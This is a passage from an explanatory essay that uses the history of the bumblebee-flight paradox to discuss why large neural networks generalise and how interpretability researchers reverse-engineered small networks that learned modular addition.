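| 2.5 m/s | 4.2 | 19% |
| 4 m/s | 1.65 | 49% |
| 4.5 m/s | 1.3 | 61% |

The body adds lift equal to less than a tenth of the bee's weight. When the bee hovers, its speed v is zero, so the calculated lift is also zero, whatever the coefficient.

The physicist Ken Zetie, whom Snopes quotes, used rounder figures in 1996: a bee weighing almost a gram, with a square centimetre of wing, flying at 1 metre per second. That bee would need a lift coefficient of about 160, so the calculation fails by a much wider margin, mostly because he made the bee so heavy and slow. Zetie concluded that the calculation proves only that bees with smooth, rigid wings cannot glide. Even whether they can glide depends on their speed. With a lift coefficient of 0.64, our worker bee could glide at about 6.4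 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3 to 5 metres per second at which bumblebees fly to flowers.

The arithmetic was correct and anyone can see that bees fly, so the error had to be in the assumptions. A quick calculation can sometimes overrule an eyewitness whose report is less certain. In the 1920s an entomologist who had seen deer botflies pass as a blur guessed their speed at 400 yards a second. The chemist Irving Langmuir calculated that such a fly would be supersonic and that the air pressure would crush its head. He then whirled a fly-sized weight on a thread and found that it looked like the reported blur at about 10 yards a second.

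### Moving the wings instead of the bee

The model's most important error is to assume that the wings travel only as fast as the bee. Dudley and Ellington got bumblebees to fly steadily in a wind tunnel by shining ultraviolet light from above and turning striped drums on either side. They filmed three bees at 5,000 frames a second, about 33 frames per wingbeat. When the 175-milligram worker flew at 1 metre per second, its wing tips moved at an average of about 7.7 metres per second.

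The rest of the wing moves more slowly than the tip, and the whole wing slows down and reverses at the end of each stroke. Lift depends on the square of the speed, so we need to average v² along the wing and through the stroke. For lift, the wing acts roughly as if all its area were 0.554 of the way to the tip, and the uneven speed adds a factor of π²/8:

average v² ≈ (π²/8) × (0.554 × 7.7)² ≈ 22.5.

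This is the same as for a fixed wing moving at 4.7 metres per second, so the lift coefficient the bee needs falls from 26 to about 1.2.

Flapping therefore resolves most, but not all, of the paradox. At a lift coefficient of 0.8, the flapping wings would still support only about two-thirds of the bee's weight. This estimate ignores the bee's forward speed and the air that its wings push downwards. Dudley and Ellington included both and still found that the bees needed an average coefficient above 1 at every speed they examined, from hovering to 4.5 metres per second.

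Their "quasi-steady" calculation assumed that, at each position, a flapping wing has the lift it would have if it had always been moving at that speed and angle. But air takes time to respond, and it keeps swirling after the wing has moved on. The missing lift had to come from these effects.

Biologists took a long time to establish even that steady aerodynamics left something out. In 1972 the zoologist Torkel Weis-Fogh wrote that he knew of no study complete enough to show whether it could account for hovering. He soon described one mechanism it omits, the "clap and fling". Some insects clap their wings together above their backs and then fling them apart, and the air that rushes into the gap gives them lift immediately. But many insects never do this, so the flight of most of them remained unexplained.

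### Smoke over a hawkmoth

In the mid-1990s Charles Ellington's group at Cambridge tethered hawkmoths, which have a wingspan of about 10 centimetres, in a wind tunnel and photographed smoke passing over their wings.

A wing stalls when it tilts so steeply that the air stops following its upper surface and the lift drops. The hawkmoth's wings were steep enough to stall, but the smoke showed the air rolling up just behind the front edge into a tight spinning cylinder, called a leading-edge vortex. The low pressure inside the vortex pulls the wing upwards. An aircraft wing can also make one if it tilts suddenly, but the vortex soon drifts away and the lift collapses. The moth's vortex stayed on the wing for most of the downstroke, until the wing was about to turn round for the next stroke.

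A moth's wing is too small and fast for anyone to see the airflow in full detail, so the group built the "flapper", a mechanical hawkmoth about ten times life size that released smoke from the front edges of its wings. *The vortex wake of a "hovering" model hawkmoth* (Van den Berg and Ellington, 1997) describes a small, strong vortex that had air flowing quickly along its core and left the wing about three-quarters of the way to the tip. The group suggested that the flow along the core keeps the vortex in place by draining it towards the tip before it can grow too large. Something similar happens on the triangular wings of some fast aircraft.

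The vortex was strong enough to account for the missing lift. The Christian Science Monitor's *'RoboMoth' Helps Solve the Great Insect-Flight Caper* reported the team's estimate that a moth could carry half its own weight. Ellington later told Discover that the vortex supplies about 70% of the lift. In December 1996, The Independent ran the headline *The flight of the bumblebee solved at last* (Arthur, 1996), although the animals in the experiment were moths.

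### A fly's wing in a tank of oil

Dickinson, Fritz-Olaf Lehmann and Sanjay Sane studied the ends of the stroke, where the wing flips over and changes direction. In 1999 they published experiments with a robot that flapped a 25-centimetre copy of a fruit fly's wing in mineral oil. They could measure the force on the wing throughout the stroke, which nobody could do on a fly.

A giant wing in oil can stand in for a tiny one in air because the pattern of flow depends on a single quantity, the Reynolds number:

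Reynolds number = speed × width of wing / kinematic viscosity.

The robot's wing was about 100 times as long and as wide as the fly's. At the same number of beats per second, it would also have moved 100 times as fast, giving a Reynolds number 10,000 times as high. But the robot flapped about 1,300 times more slowly, and the oil's kinematic viscosity (its stickiness divided by its density) was nearly 8 times that of air. Together, these two changes reduce the Reynolds number by a factor of about 10,000, to about the same as the fly's.

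The robot's wing had a leading-edge vortex in the middle of each stroke, as the hawkmoth's did. It also produced bursts of force at the ends of the stroke that the vortex did not explain. One came from the wing's flip. A rotating wing drags air round with it, as a ball with backspin does, and this adds lift if the wing flips just before it reverses. If it flips too late, the same effect pushes the wing down.

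The other burst came just after the reversal, when the wing ran back into air it had set moving on the previous stroke. The wing meets this air faster than it would meet still air, which adds force. Dickinson's group called this wake capture and tested it by stopping the wing at the end of a stroke. The force did not vanish at once, because the moving air was still pushing on the wing.

An experiment with a similar robot cast doubt on part of the Cambridge explanation. Plus Magazine reports that Dickinson and James Birch used an enlarged robotic fruit fly in oil to test whether flow towards the wing tip holds the vortex in place, and concluded that it could not do so throughout the stroke. Asked several years after the headline how the bumblebee flies, Dickinson answered, "We still don't know for sure." The remaining question was narrower than Magnan's, because both groups agreed that the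 vortex was there but disagreed about why it stayed.

### Honeybees and bumblebees

Bees turned out to differ from moths and fruit flies. In 2005 Douglas Altshuler, Dickinson and colleagues filmed hovering honeybees and found that they beat their wings about 230 times a second. Each stroke covered only about 90 degrees, much less than in the other insects they compared. Small insects usually beat their wings faster than large ones, but a fruit fly, which weighs a tiny fraction of what a honeybee does, beats its wings only about 200 times a second. Dickinson's explanation, given in *Deciphering the Mystery of Bee Flight* (2005), is that a bee's flight muscles produce enough power only if they work fast and at a constant rate.

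When the researchers made a robot copy the honeybee's wingbeat, they measured large forces at the beginning, middle and end of each stroke. The flip and the wake therefore matter more to a honeybee than to an insect with long strokes, which gets most of its lift in the middle. They then let bees fly in a mixture of oxygen and helium, which is much thinner than air. The bees kept almost the same wingbeat rate but lengthened their strokes by nearly half, so their wings moved about 1.5 times as fast and v² in the lift formula increased by a factor of about 2.2.

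It was 2009 before Richard Bomphrey, Graham Taylor and Adrian Thomas published smoke pictures of bumblebees in free flight, hovering, turning and moving slowly along a wind tunnel. The bumblebees had leading-edge vortices too. In most insects studied before, the airflows over the left and right wings joined up, but each bumblebee wing shed separate vortices from its tip and its base, which wastes energy. Bomphrey and colleagues could not tell whether the bee's anatomy forces this pattern on it or whether the pattern helps the bee steer by letting each wing work independently.

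Later measurements have shown that the airflow is more complicated, but they have not brought back the paradox. *Multiple leading edge vortices of unexpected strength in freely flying hawkmoth* describes a single attached vortex near the base of the wing, several at once halfway along, and air that separates from the wing near the tip. In *Science finally explains how bees fly*, a forum post about a New Scientist article, Turner says that a more recent analysis treats the vortex as a way for the wing to work at steep angles without stalling, rather than as a source of extra lift in itself. *Butterfly Clap–Fling Flight Mechanisms Observed by Schlieren Imaging*, from 2026, calls butterfly flight comparatively underexplored.

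### Two comparisons with neural networks

People can use the bumblebee comparison to argue that the mystery of neural networks is a myth. On this view, "nobody understands neural networks" is like "science proves that bumblebees can't fly", a line that people repeat because it is fun to see experts baffled. Guest and colleagues hold a similar view, but attribute the repetition more to marketing than to fun.

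The two sayings have different origins, which is a reason to doubt this comparison. No scientist is known to have stood by the claim about bees. Magnan disowned it at once, and the man at the dinner, if he existed, eventually saw his mistake. But neural network researchers themselves say that they lack an explanation, and some specify that they lack an account of the steps by which a trained model gets its answers. Some claims about networks do get exaggerated as people repeat them, much as the 1968 book misreported Magnan's remark as careful studies of bumblebees. For instance, "we have not worked out the algorithm" becomes "nobody can ever know".

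Other people use the bumblebee for almost the opposite purpose, as an example of something that worked although the available theory gave no reason to expect it. Large neural networks likewise do well on new inputs, although older learning theory gave no good reason to expect this. When a theory fails in this way, it makes sense to look for the bad assumption. Peterson (1997) makes this point in *Flight of the Bumblebee*, where he says the real lesson of the dinner story is the difference between a thing and a mathematical model of it.

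The bumblebee can serve both purposes because the saying combines two claims. The first, that science proves bees cannot fly, was never true. The second, that scientists cannot explain how bees fly, was true in 1934, as Magnan acknowledged. It was still largely true in 1972, and the main answer came only in 1996. Bees flew equally well with or without an explanation, just as Dunlop's tyres worked. In 1950, a person would have been right to dismiss the supposed proof, but wrong to conclude that experts must therefore know how a bee stays up.

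The decades of delay also suggest that knowing the laws of the parts is not enough. Physicists had the equations for the motion of air by the 1840s, almost a century before Magnan's book. The leading-edge vortex follows from those equations, but nobody had worked out that it would form on an insect's wing and stay there. Researchers found it by putting smoke in the air and watching how it moved. They then learned what the flip contributes by changing its timing and measuring the force, an experiment similar to an ablation on a neural network.

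Biologists had two advantages that people who study networks may lack. They knew how much lift they had to explain, because the wings needed a lift coefficient above 1 and steady air gave at most 0.8. Someone who says "We do not know the algorithm" has no such figure for judging when an explanation is complete. Biologists could also expect much of what they learned from one animal to hold for others, because hawkmoths, fruit flies and bumblebees all have a leading-edge vortex. The two XOR networks, by contrast, used different methods for the same task.

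## Networks that fit random labels: why older theory did not predict success

Learning theory gave researchers little reason to expect large neural networks to do well on new inputs, because a model flexible enough to fit any data can also fit the errors in it. If ten measurements, each slightly off, lie roughly along a straight line, the line misses most of them by a little. A polynomial with ten constants passes exactly through all ten, but it can swing wildly between them because it has fitted the measurement errors as well as the trend. Statisticians call this overfitting. In a standard textbook, Hastie and colleagues warn that a model with no error on its training data "will typically generalize poorly".

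### The price of a flexible model

The theory assumes that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. A rule's true error is the chance that it gets a new example wrong, and its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Theorists want to use the training error, which anyone can measure, to put a limit on the true error.

If a rule is chosen before anyone looks at the data, the chance that its training error on n examples is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). But training chooses a rule after seeing the data, and the best of many rules may fit that data by chance. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, there is about a 62% chance that somebody gets all ten right.

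To allow for luck, theorists multiply the chance by M, the number of rules the model can represent. If we call the result δ and solve for ε, we get a standard generalisation bound:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails. The added term shrinks with more examples and grows with more possible rules. With 50,000 examples, a million possible rules and a δ of 5%, the term is 0.013. A rule with a training error of 2% then has a true error of at most 3.3%. For a network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, M is 2 to the power of about 53 million. The added term is then about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, so the bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

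Sharper bounds replace ln M with a measure of the model's capacity. Capacity is how flexibly a model can fit any possible set of labels (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*). The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the size of the largest set of examples that the model can label in every possible way. For a single logistic unit with two inputs, this is three. The unit can label three well-placed points in all eight ways, but it cannot produce every labelling of any four points, as XOR shows for the corners of a square.

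A model's capacity can be very different from its number of weights. A model that answers "yes" whenever sin(ax) is positive has one adjustable number, a, but its capacity is infinite, because a larger a makes the wave change sign more often.

A guarantee of this kind holds for any source of data only if the model's capacity is finite, and it gets stronger as the capacity gets smaller. Statisticians therefore advised choosing a simple model or using regularisation, which accepts a slightly worse fit in return for a simpler solution. Large networks had far too much capacity in theory. One possible explanation for their success was that training might reach only a few of the rules a network could represent, so that its capacity in practice was small.

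### Fifty thousand random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ruled this out with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several networks on the correct labels, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same kinds of network again. One ship might now be labelled "frog" and the next "deer", so the networks could fit the labels only by memorising them.

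| Network | Weights | True labels: training error | True labels: test error | Random labels: training error | Random labels: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

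The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better on new photographs than guessing among ten classes, which is wrong 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the training settings for the random labels, and training took only modestly longer than with true labels. On the larger ImageNet collection, a network memorised 95% of about 1.3 million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could even memorise labels for images made of random pixels.

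When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks were evidently learning what remained of the real pattern while memorising the corrupted labels.

The networks in the table were trained without the usual regularisation. The small Inception network still did well on true labels, with a test error of 14.3%. Regularising it by randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights reduced that error to 11%.

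Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each with only 2n + d weights. For these photographs, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

The proof uses d weights to turn each image into a single number, different for every image, and then gives each image its own hidden unit. For example, three images might have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the labels 1, 0 and 1. The three units subtract 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 respectively from an image's number and replace negative results with zero. For the first image, only the first unit is active. It produces 0.5, so an output weight of 2 gives the right label. For the second image, the first unit contributes 3 and the second unit produces 0.5, so the second output weight must be −6 to bring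 the total to 0. By the same method, the third output weight must be 10. The network gets all three images right, but for a new image with the number 2.5 it outputs −2, although the labels are only 0 and 1.

### Correct bounds that explain nothing

A bound based on capacity limits the true error to the training error plus a term that depends on the model and the number of examples, but not on the labels. The bound has to hold for every source of data, including one that labels photographs at random. With random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of 0% and a true error of about 90%, so the added term must be at least about 90%. The term is the same for true labels, so the bound can at best limit the error on them to about 90%, when the measured error was 14%.

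An error of 14% is consistent with the theory, because it is below the limit of 90%. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a model needs low capacity to have a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data, but a model without that guarantee can still generalise well on data that suits it. These bounds were correct but too weak to explain the networks' success, unlike the bumblebee calculation, which gave a wrong answer.

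The experiment used the same architecture, update rule and number of examples in both cases and changed only the labels. Any explanation of the 14% therefore has to involve the data.

### Test error that falls twice

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern now known as double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises as the model starts to overfit. The error peaks around the size at which the model can just fit the training data perfectly, then falls again in larger models, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

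An invented example with two training examples shows how this can happen. The correct answer is always the average of two inputs. The first example has the inputs 1 and 1 and the answer 1. The second has the inputs 1 and 1.1, so the answer should be 1.05, but someone wrote down 1.2. We fit three models:

- The first model has one weight and uses only the first input.
- The second has two weights and uses both inputs.
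- The third has an extra weight for an irrelevant input, which is 1 in the second example and 0 everywhere else.

If more than one set of weights fits perfectly, we take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The new example has inputs 2 and 0, so the correct answer is 1.

| Number of weights | Best weights | Fits both training examples? | Answer for the new example |
|---|---|---|---|
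| 1 | 1.1 | No | 2.2 |
| 2 | −1 and 2 | Yes | −2 |
| 3 | 0.49, 0.51 and 0.15 | Yes | 0.99 |

Only one pair of weights fits the data perfectly, and it has to be extreme to reproduce the mistake in the data. Adding a third weight allows many perfect fits. In the fit with the smallest weights overall, the third weight accounts for nearly all of the mistake, and the other two stay close to their correct values of one half. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe how Peter Bartlett and others found a similar division in much larger linear models, where a smooth part makes good predictions and a "spiky" part memorises.

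The example works because we chose the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Extra weights alone would not have helped, since some of the other perfect fits predict new data very badly. To explain double descent in a real network, researchers need to know why training ends at one of the good fits.

### Which perfect fit training reaches

In simple models, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data, even though nothing in the training objective favours small weights. The two-weight model from earlier has one training example, with two inputs of 2 and the answer 6. If both weights start at zero, they both end at 1.5. Their squares add up to 4.5, less than for any other pair that fits.

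Zhang and colleagues gave the general reason. In a linear model, every step of gradient descent adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits the training data perfectly, and it has the smallest weights of any perfect fit. The researchers also warned that smaller weights do not always mean fewer errors on new data. One of their linear models misread 1.2% of the handwritten digits in a test. Processing the images first halved the error, although the size of the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, rose from about 220 to 390.

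Nobody has an equally exact result for ordinary deep networks. The best-understood intermediate case is a deep linear network, which has several layers but does not replace negative sums with zero. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

Gradient descent may not be the main reason networks generalise. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that the architecture makes good solutions so common that almost any method that reaches a perfect fit will find one. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by choosing weights at random until they found a set with a low training error. The resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Random search is far too slow for a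 large network, but the result suggests that gradient descent is not essential for generalisation.

### A bound based on file size

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists had a better kind of bound all along. It replaces ln M with ln(1/P), where P is a share of credit that we give to each rule before seeing the data. The shares can add up to at most 1. If M rules get equal shares, P is 1/M and we have the old bound again. But we can give more credit to rules with short descriptions, for example by roughly halving the share for every extra bit. For a network that compresses to a file of C bits, the bound becomes

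true error ≤ training error + √((0.69·C + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With 50,000 examples, a δ of 5% and a file of 2,000 bits, the added term is about 0.12. The number of weights in the network before compression does not matter.

A network that has memorised random labels cannot be compressed nearly as well. Anyone with the file and the photographs could run the network and recover every label. A random list of 50,000 labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so the file will almost certainly be at least about that long. The added term is then at least 1.07, so the bound does not rule out any error rate. This is correct for a network that is wrong on 90% of new photographs. A bound based on capacity cannot distinguish this network from one trained on the true labels.

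In 2022 Sanae Lotfi, Wilson and colleagues used this approach to show with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

### Wilson's case against the mystery

Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Part of the argument is that much simpler models behave in the same supposedly strange ways. Wilson fits data with a polynomial that includes powers of x up to 150 and charges a penalty of

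γ^j·w²

for a weight w on the j-th power, where γ is more than 1. The curves x and x⁵ both pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but if γ is 2, the first costs 2 and the second costs 32. The polynomial fits smooth data with a smooth curve, because that is cheapest, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly if the data demand it. Anyone who finds neural networks mysterious for this reason should find the polynomial mysterious too.

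Other old methods behave similarly. Wilson uses a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, to reproduce Zhang and colleagues' experiment on partly corrupted labels, and also shows double descent in a linear model. Physicists had described double descent by 1989, three decades before it became famous.

Wilson calls the common principle a soft inductive bias, which means allowing every solution but favouring some over others. The older advice was to exclude complicated solutions altogether. Wilson tested a polynomial with powers up to 15 and a penalty that rises with the power. It did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same size, on simple and complicated data, with few examples or many.

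Wilson then explains why adding weights to a network can help. A larger network can represent more rules, and after training it often compresses to a smaller file than a smaller network does. One reason may be that large networks have more "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the weights hardly affect the error, so the weights can be rounded heavily to save space. Wilson adds that real-world data tend to have short descriptions, so a network that favours simple rules will suit many different problems.

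The mathematics is also old. Versions of the bound date from 1984 and the 1990s, and the basic idea is in a well-known textbook. When Zhang and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they gave this line of work a single sentence, as Wilson complains.

Wilson does not claim that researchers fully understand deep learning, and calls it an open question why larger networks favour compressible solutions more strongly. It is also unclear why networks are so good at learning which inputs to treat as similar. Photographs of two people facing the same way may have hardly any pixels in common, but a network trained to judge the angle of a face learns to represent them alike. Surprisingly, researchers can also often connect the weights of two separately trained networks by a path on which the training error stays near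 zero, even though the networks along the way make different predictions on new data.

Wilson is convincing on the narrower question of how a model that can memorise noise can also generalise. The polynomial can do both, and polynomials are well understood.

### Why simple rules should predict well

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may favour simple solutions but ask why simple solutions should be right. In the older theory, simplicity was a property of the whole set of rules a model could represent, and a theorem connected it to generalisation without assuming that the world is simple. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of one solution, which depends on how we describe the solution.

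Starting from zero, the two-weight model ended at weights of 1.5 and 1.5, so it outputs 3 for a new example with inputs 2 and 0. If we record the second input in units twice as large, such as pairs of shoes instead of single shoes, the training inputs become 2 and 1 instead of 2 and 2, and gradient descent ends at 2.4 and 1.2. The model then outputs 4.8 for the same new example. Each solution has the smallest weights that fit the data in its units, and we can't determine from the data which units to use.

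The file-size bound is a theorem about a single solution, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this does not fully answer the objection, because the bound gives a useful limit only if the data suit a description language chosen in advance. A short file justifies trust in that network on data from the same source, but it does not explain why there was a short rule for telling cats from ships. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg makes the related point that finding a preference for simplicity in networks "can only be a starting point", because every method of prediction favours what is short in some language.

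*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) agrees that a soft preference cannot rule out overfitting unless the preference happens to suit the problem. It compares the difficulty to justifying our confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow. But this philosophical problem affects every science. Physicists who predict how a coin will land also assume that the laws of motion will not change overnight, and we don't usually say that they therefore don't understand coin tosses.

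We can ask more specifically which regularities in photographs and text make networks successful. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, argue that real images have characteristic statistical patterns, including correlations among many pixels at once, and that networks are well suited to finding them. Damien Teney and colleagues found that networks' usual bias towards simplicity is nearly ideal for classifying images but less suitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Experiments can test these claims, but not the claim that the world is simple.

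### Evidence for a general theory

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and 12 others, accepts that explanations like Wilson's capture important principles. It argues that researchers must now work out how training puts those principles into practice, and gives evidence that they have begun to do so.

One example concerns step size. In the earlier model with one weight, the slope of the error rises by 8 for every unit increase in the weight. This figure is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the best weight by

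1 − 8 × step size.

This factor is 0.2 for a step size of 0.1 and −1.4 for 0.3, which is why the larger step size made the weight overshoot by more and more. In general, training on such a curve is stable only if the curvature is below 2 divided by the step size. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the largest curvature typically rises to about this limit and stays there. Theorists have worked out that it stops rising because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, and their equations closely match the measured path of the weights. They still cannot fully explain why the curvature rises to begin with.

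Theory has also had some practical use. Developers normally have to search for a new step size when they make a network wider. If they use theory to decide how to scale the starting weights and the updates, the best step size for a small network stays nearly the best for a large one, so they can search on the small network and use less compute.

Different networks also behave alike in ways that suggest a common explanation. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. But the paper lists open problems, including how to derive the exponents in scaling laws and whether deep networks minimise any precise measure of complexity. It predicts that a theory will solve problems like these within the next decade.

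In *Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about the paper, the reviewer finds the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case that it will be useful. The reviewer considers the step-size rule the main practical success, but says that people can also find it by experiment or derive it from a toy model. Deep learning engineers had told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models.

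### What a theory of generalisation would leave out

For the question of understanding, the reviewer's most important objection is that the proposed theory offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network". The paper largely agrees. It aims to describe training through broad statistics, as physics might, and leaves the study of particular mechanisms to mechanistic interpretability, which it compares to biology.

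We calculate the file-size bound from the training error, the number of examples and the length of the compressed file. The two XOR networks both have a training error of zero on the same four examples, and since they have the same wiring, we could store them in files of the same length. The bound would then be identical for both, although one network counts its inputs and the other compares them. Even if we had a perfect theory of why networks like these succeed on the task they trained for, we might still not know which method either of them uses.

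By contrast, knowing a particular network's algorithm can show, without any statistics, whether the network generalises. In the three-neuron network that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, the second and third neurons together always contribute b. The first neuron adds a − b if a is larger, so the output is a. Otherwise it adds nothing, and the output is b. The network is therefore right for every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has tried.

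## Modular addition: what small networks were found to compute

A person can choose the nine weights of the network that returns the larger of two numbers, and so can know how it works. The best-studied network whose weights came from training does a kind of addition people use to read a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, so on a twelve-hour dial 7 + 8 = 3. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. They add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is 12 or more. The same rule works with other whole numbers in place of 12. Modulo 113, for example, 60 + 70 = 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

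The complete table of sums modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, each of which can be worked out with simple arithmetic. People understand this data, so the example doesn't fit Guest and colleagues' claim that what people fail to understand about networks is the data.

### A network that learned late

Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on part of a table of this kind and tested them on the rest (*Grokking*, 2022). Some networks fitted their training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, then got the new ones right after much more training. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

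In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one such network. It was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a single layer and about 227,000 weights. An attention step combined information from the two numbers, 512 neurons processed the result, and the network produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the table, about 3,830 sums, for 40,000 steps. They used a form of gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

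After about 1,400 steps the network had memorised its training sums but still got most others wrong. At around 10,000 steps its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turned numbers into angles and added the angles. On a twelve-hour dial each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The network would represent each angle by its cosine, which is how far up the hour hand points, and its sine, which is how far it points to the right:

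| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 210° | −0.866 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 240° | −0.5 | −0.866 |

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

A hand with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 points straight to the right, at 3 o'clock. The network still has to turn this into an answer, so it gives each candidate c the score

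cos(2π(a + b − c)/12).

The score is 1 for c = 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9, which is on the opposite side of the dial. The network outputs the c with the highest score, in this case 3.

For 113 numbers the network added up several such scores:

score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The frequency k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.998, hardly less than the right answer. With k = 14, neighbouring numbers are about 45 degrees apart, but numbers that differ by 8 almost coincide, because 8 × 14 = 112 is nearly a whole number of turns. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 together. If all five count equally, the scores are:

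| Error in the answer | Score with k = 14 only | Score with all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, which takes one line of code. The training code contains nothing about circles, cosines or the number 14.

### Removing everything except five waves

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Before any changes, its loss on new sums was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it assigned almost all of the probability to the right answer. They then separated its output scores into waves of different frequencies. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they kept only those five.

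The second result is more impressive because no other frequency was left that could have produced the answers. The researchers also found that the output weights use ten combinations of the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When they kept only these ten, the loss halved. When they removed only these ten, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers (a loss of ln 113, or 4.73).

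They then replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each with a single frequency. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change. Such formulas fitted the other 79 neurons less well, so the researchers explained the algorithm more completely than they explained the individual neurons.

### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training sums without them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 steps, the network relied increasingly on the frequencies, while its results on new sums hardly changed. Over roughly the next 5,000 steps, the memorised answers faded and the results on new sums suddenly improved. Someone who tested only the answers at step 9,000 would have concluded that the network had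 learned nothing but its training sums.

Weight decay seems to drive the change. Both methods fit the training sums, but adding angles does so with smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that Varma and colleagues used this idea of two competing methods to predict new effects and then found them. One is "ungrokking", in which a network loses the general method when training continues on too few examples.

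Wang, Yao and colleagues showed how much can depend on the strength of the decay. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a simpler network, with no attention, on 80% of the sums modulo 113 and gave a tenth of the training sums random answers:

| Weight decay | Correct training sums | Random answers | New sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | All wrong |
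| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Nearly all right |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Ignored | Nearly all right |
| 0.001 | Not learned | Not learned | Not learned |

With a decay of 0.0001, one network had both memorised the random answers and learned to add.

The delay is not essential. Nanda and colleagues found that it disappeared when they supplied enough of the table. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, removed the delay from arithmetic tasks and produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, though they could explain it afterwards.

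### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the first only in their random starting weights. All four added angles, but with other frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some networks used a different procedure. They trained transformers on 80% of the 3,481 sums modulo 59. In an ordinary transformer, the attention step computes from the input how much weight to give each number. In some of their networks, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always had equal weight. This removed the network's easiest way to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which the trigonometric identities require.

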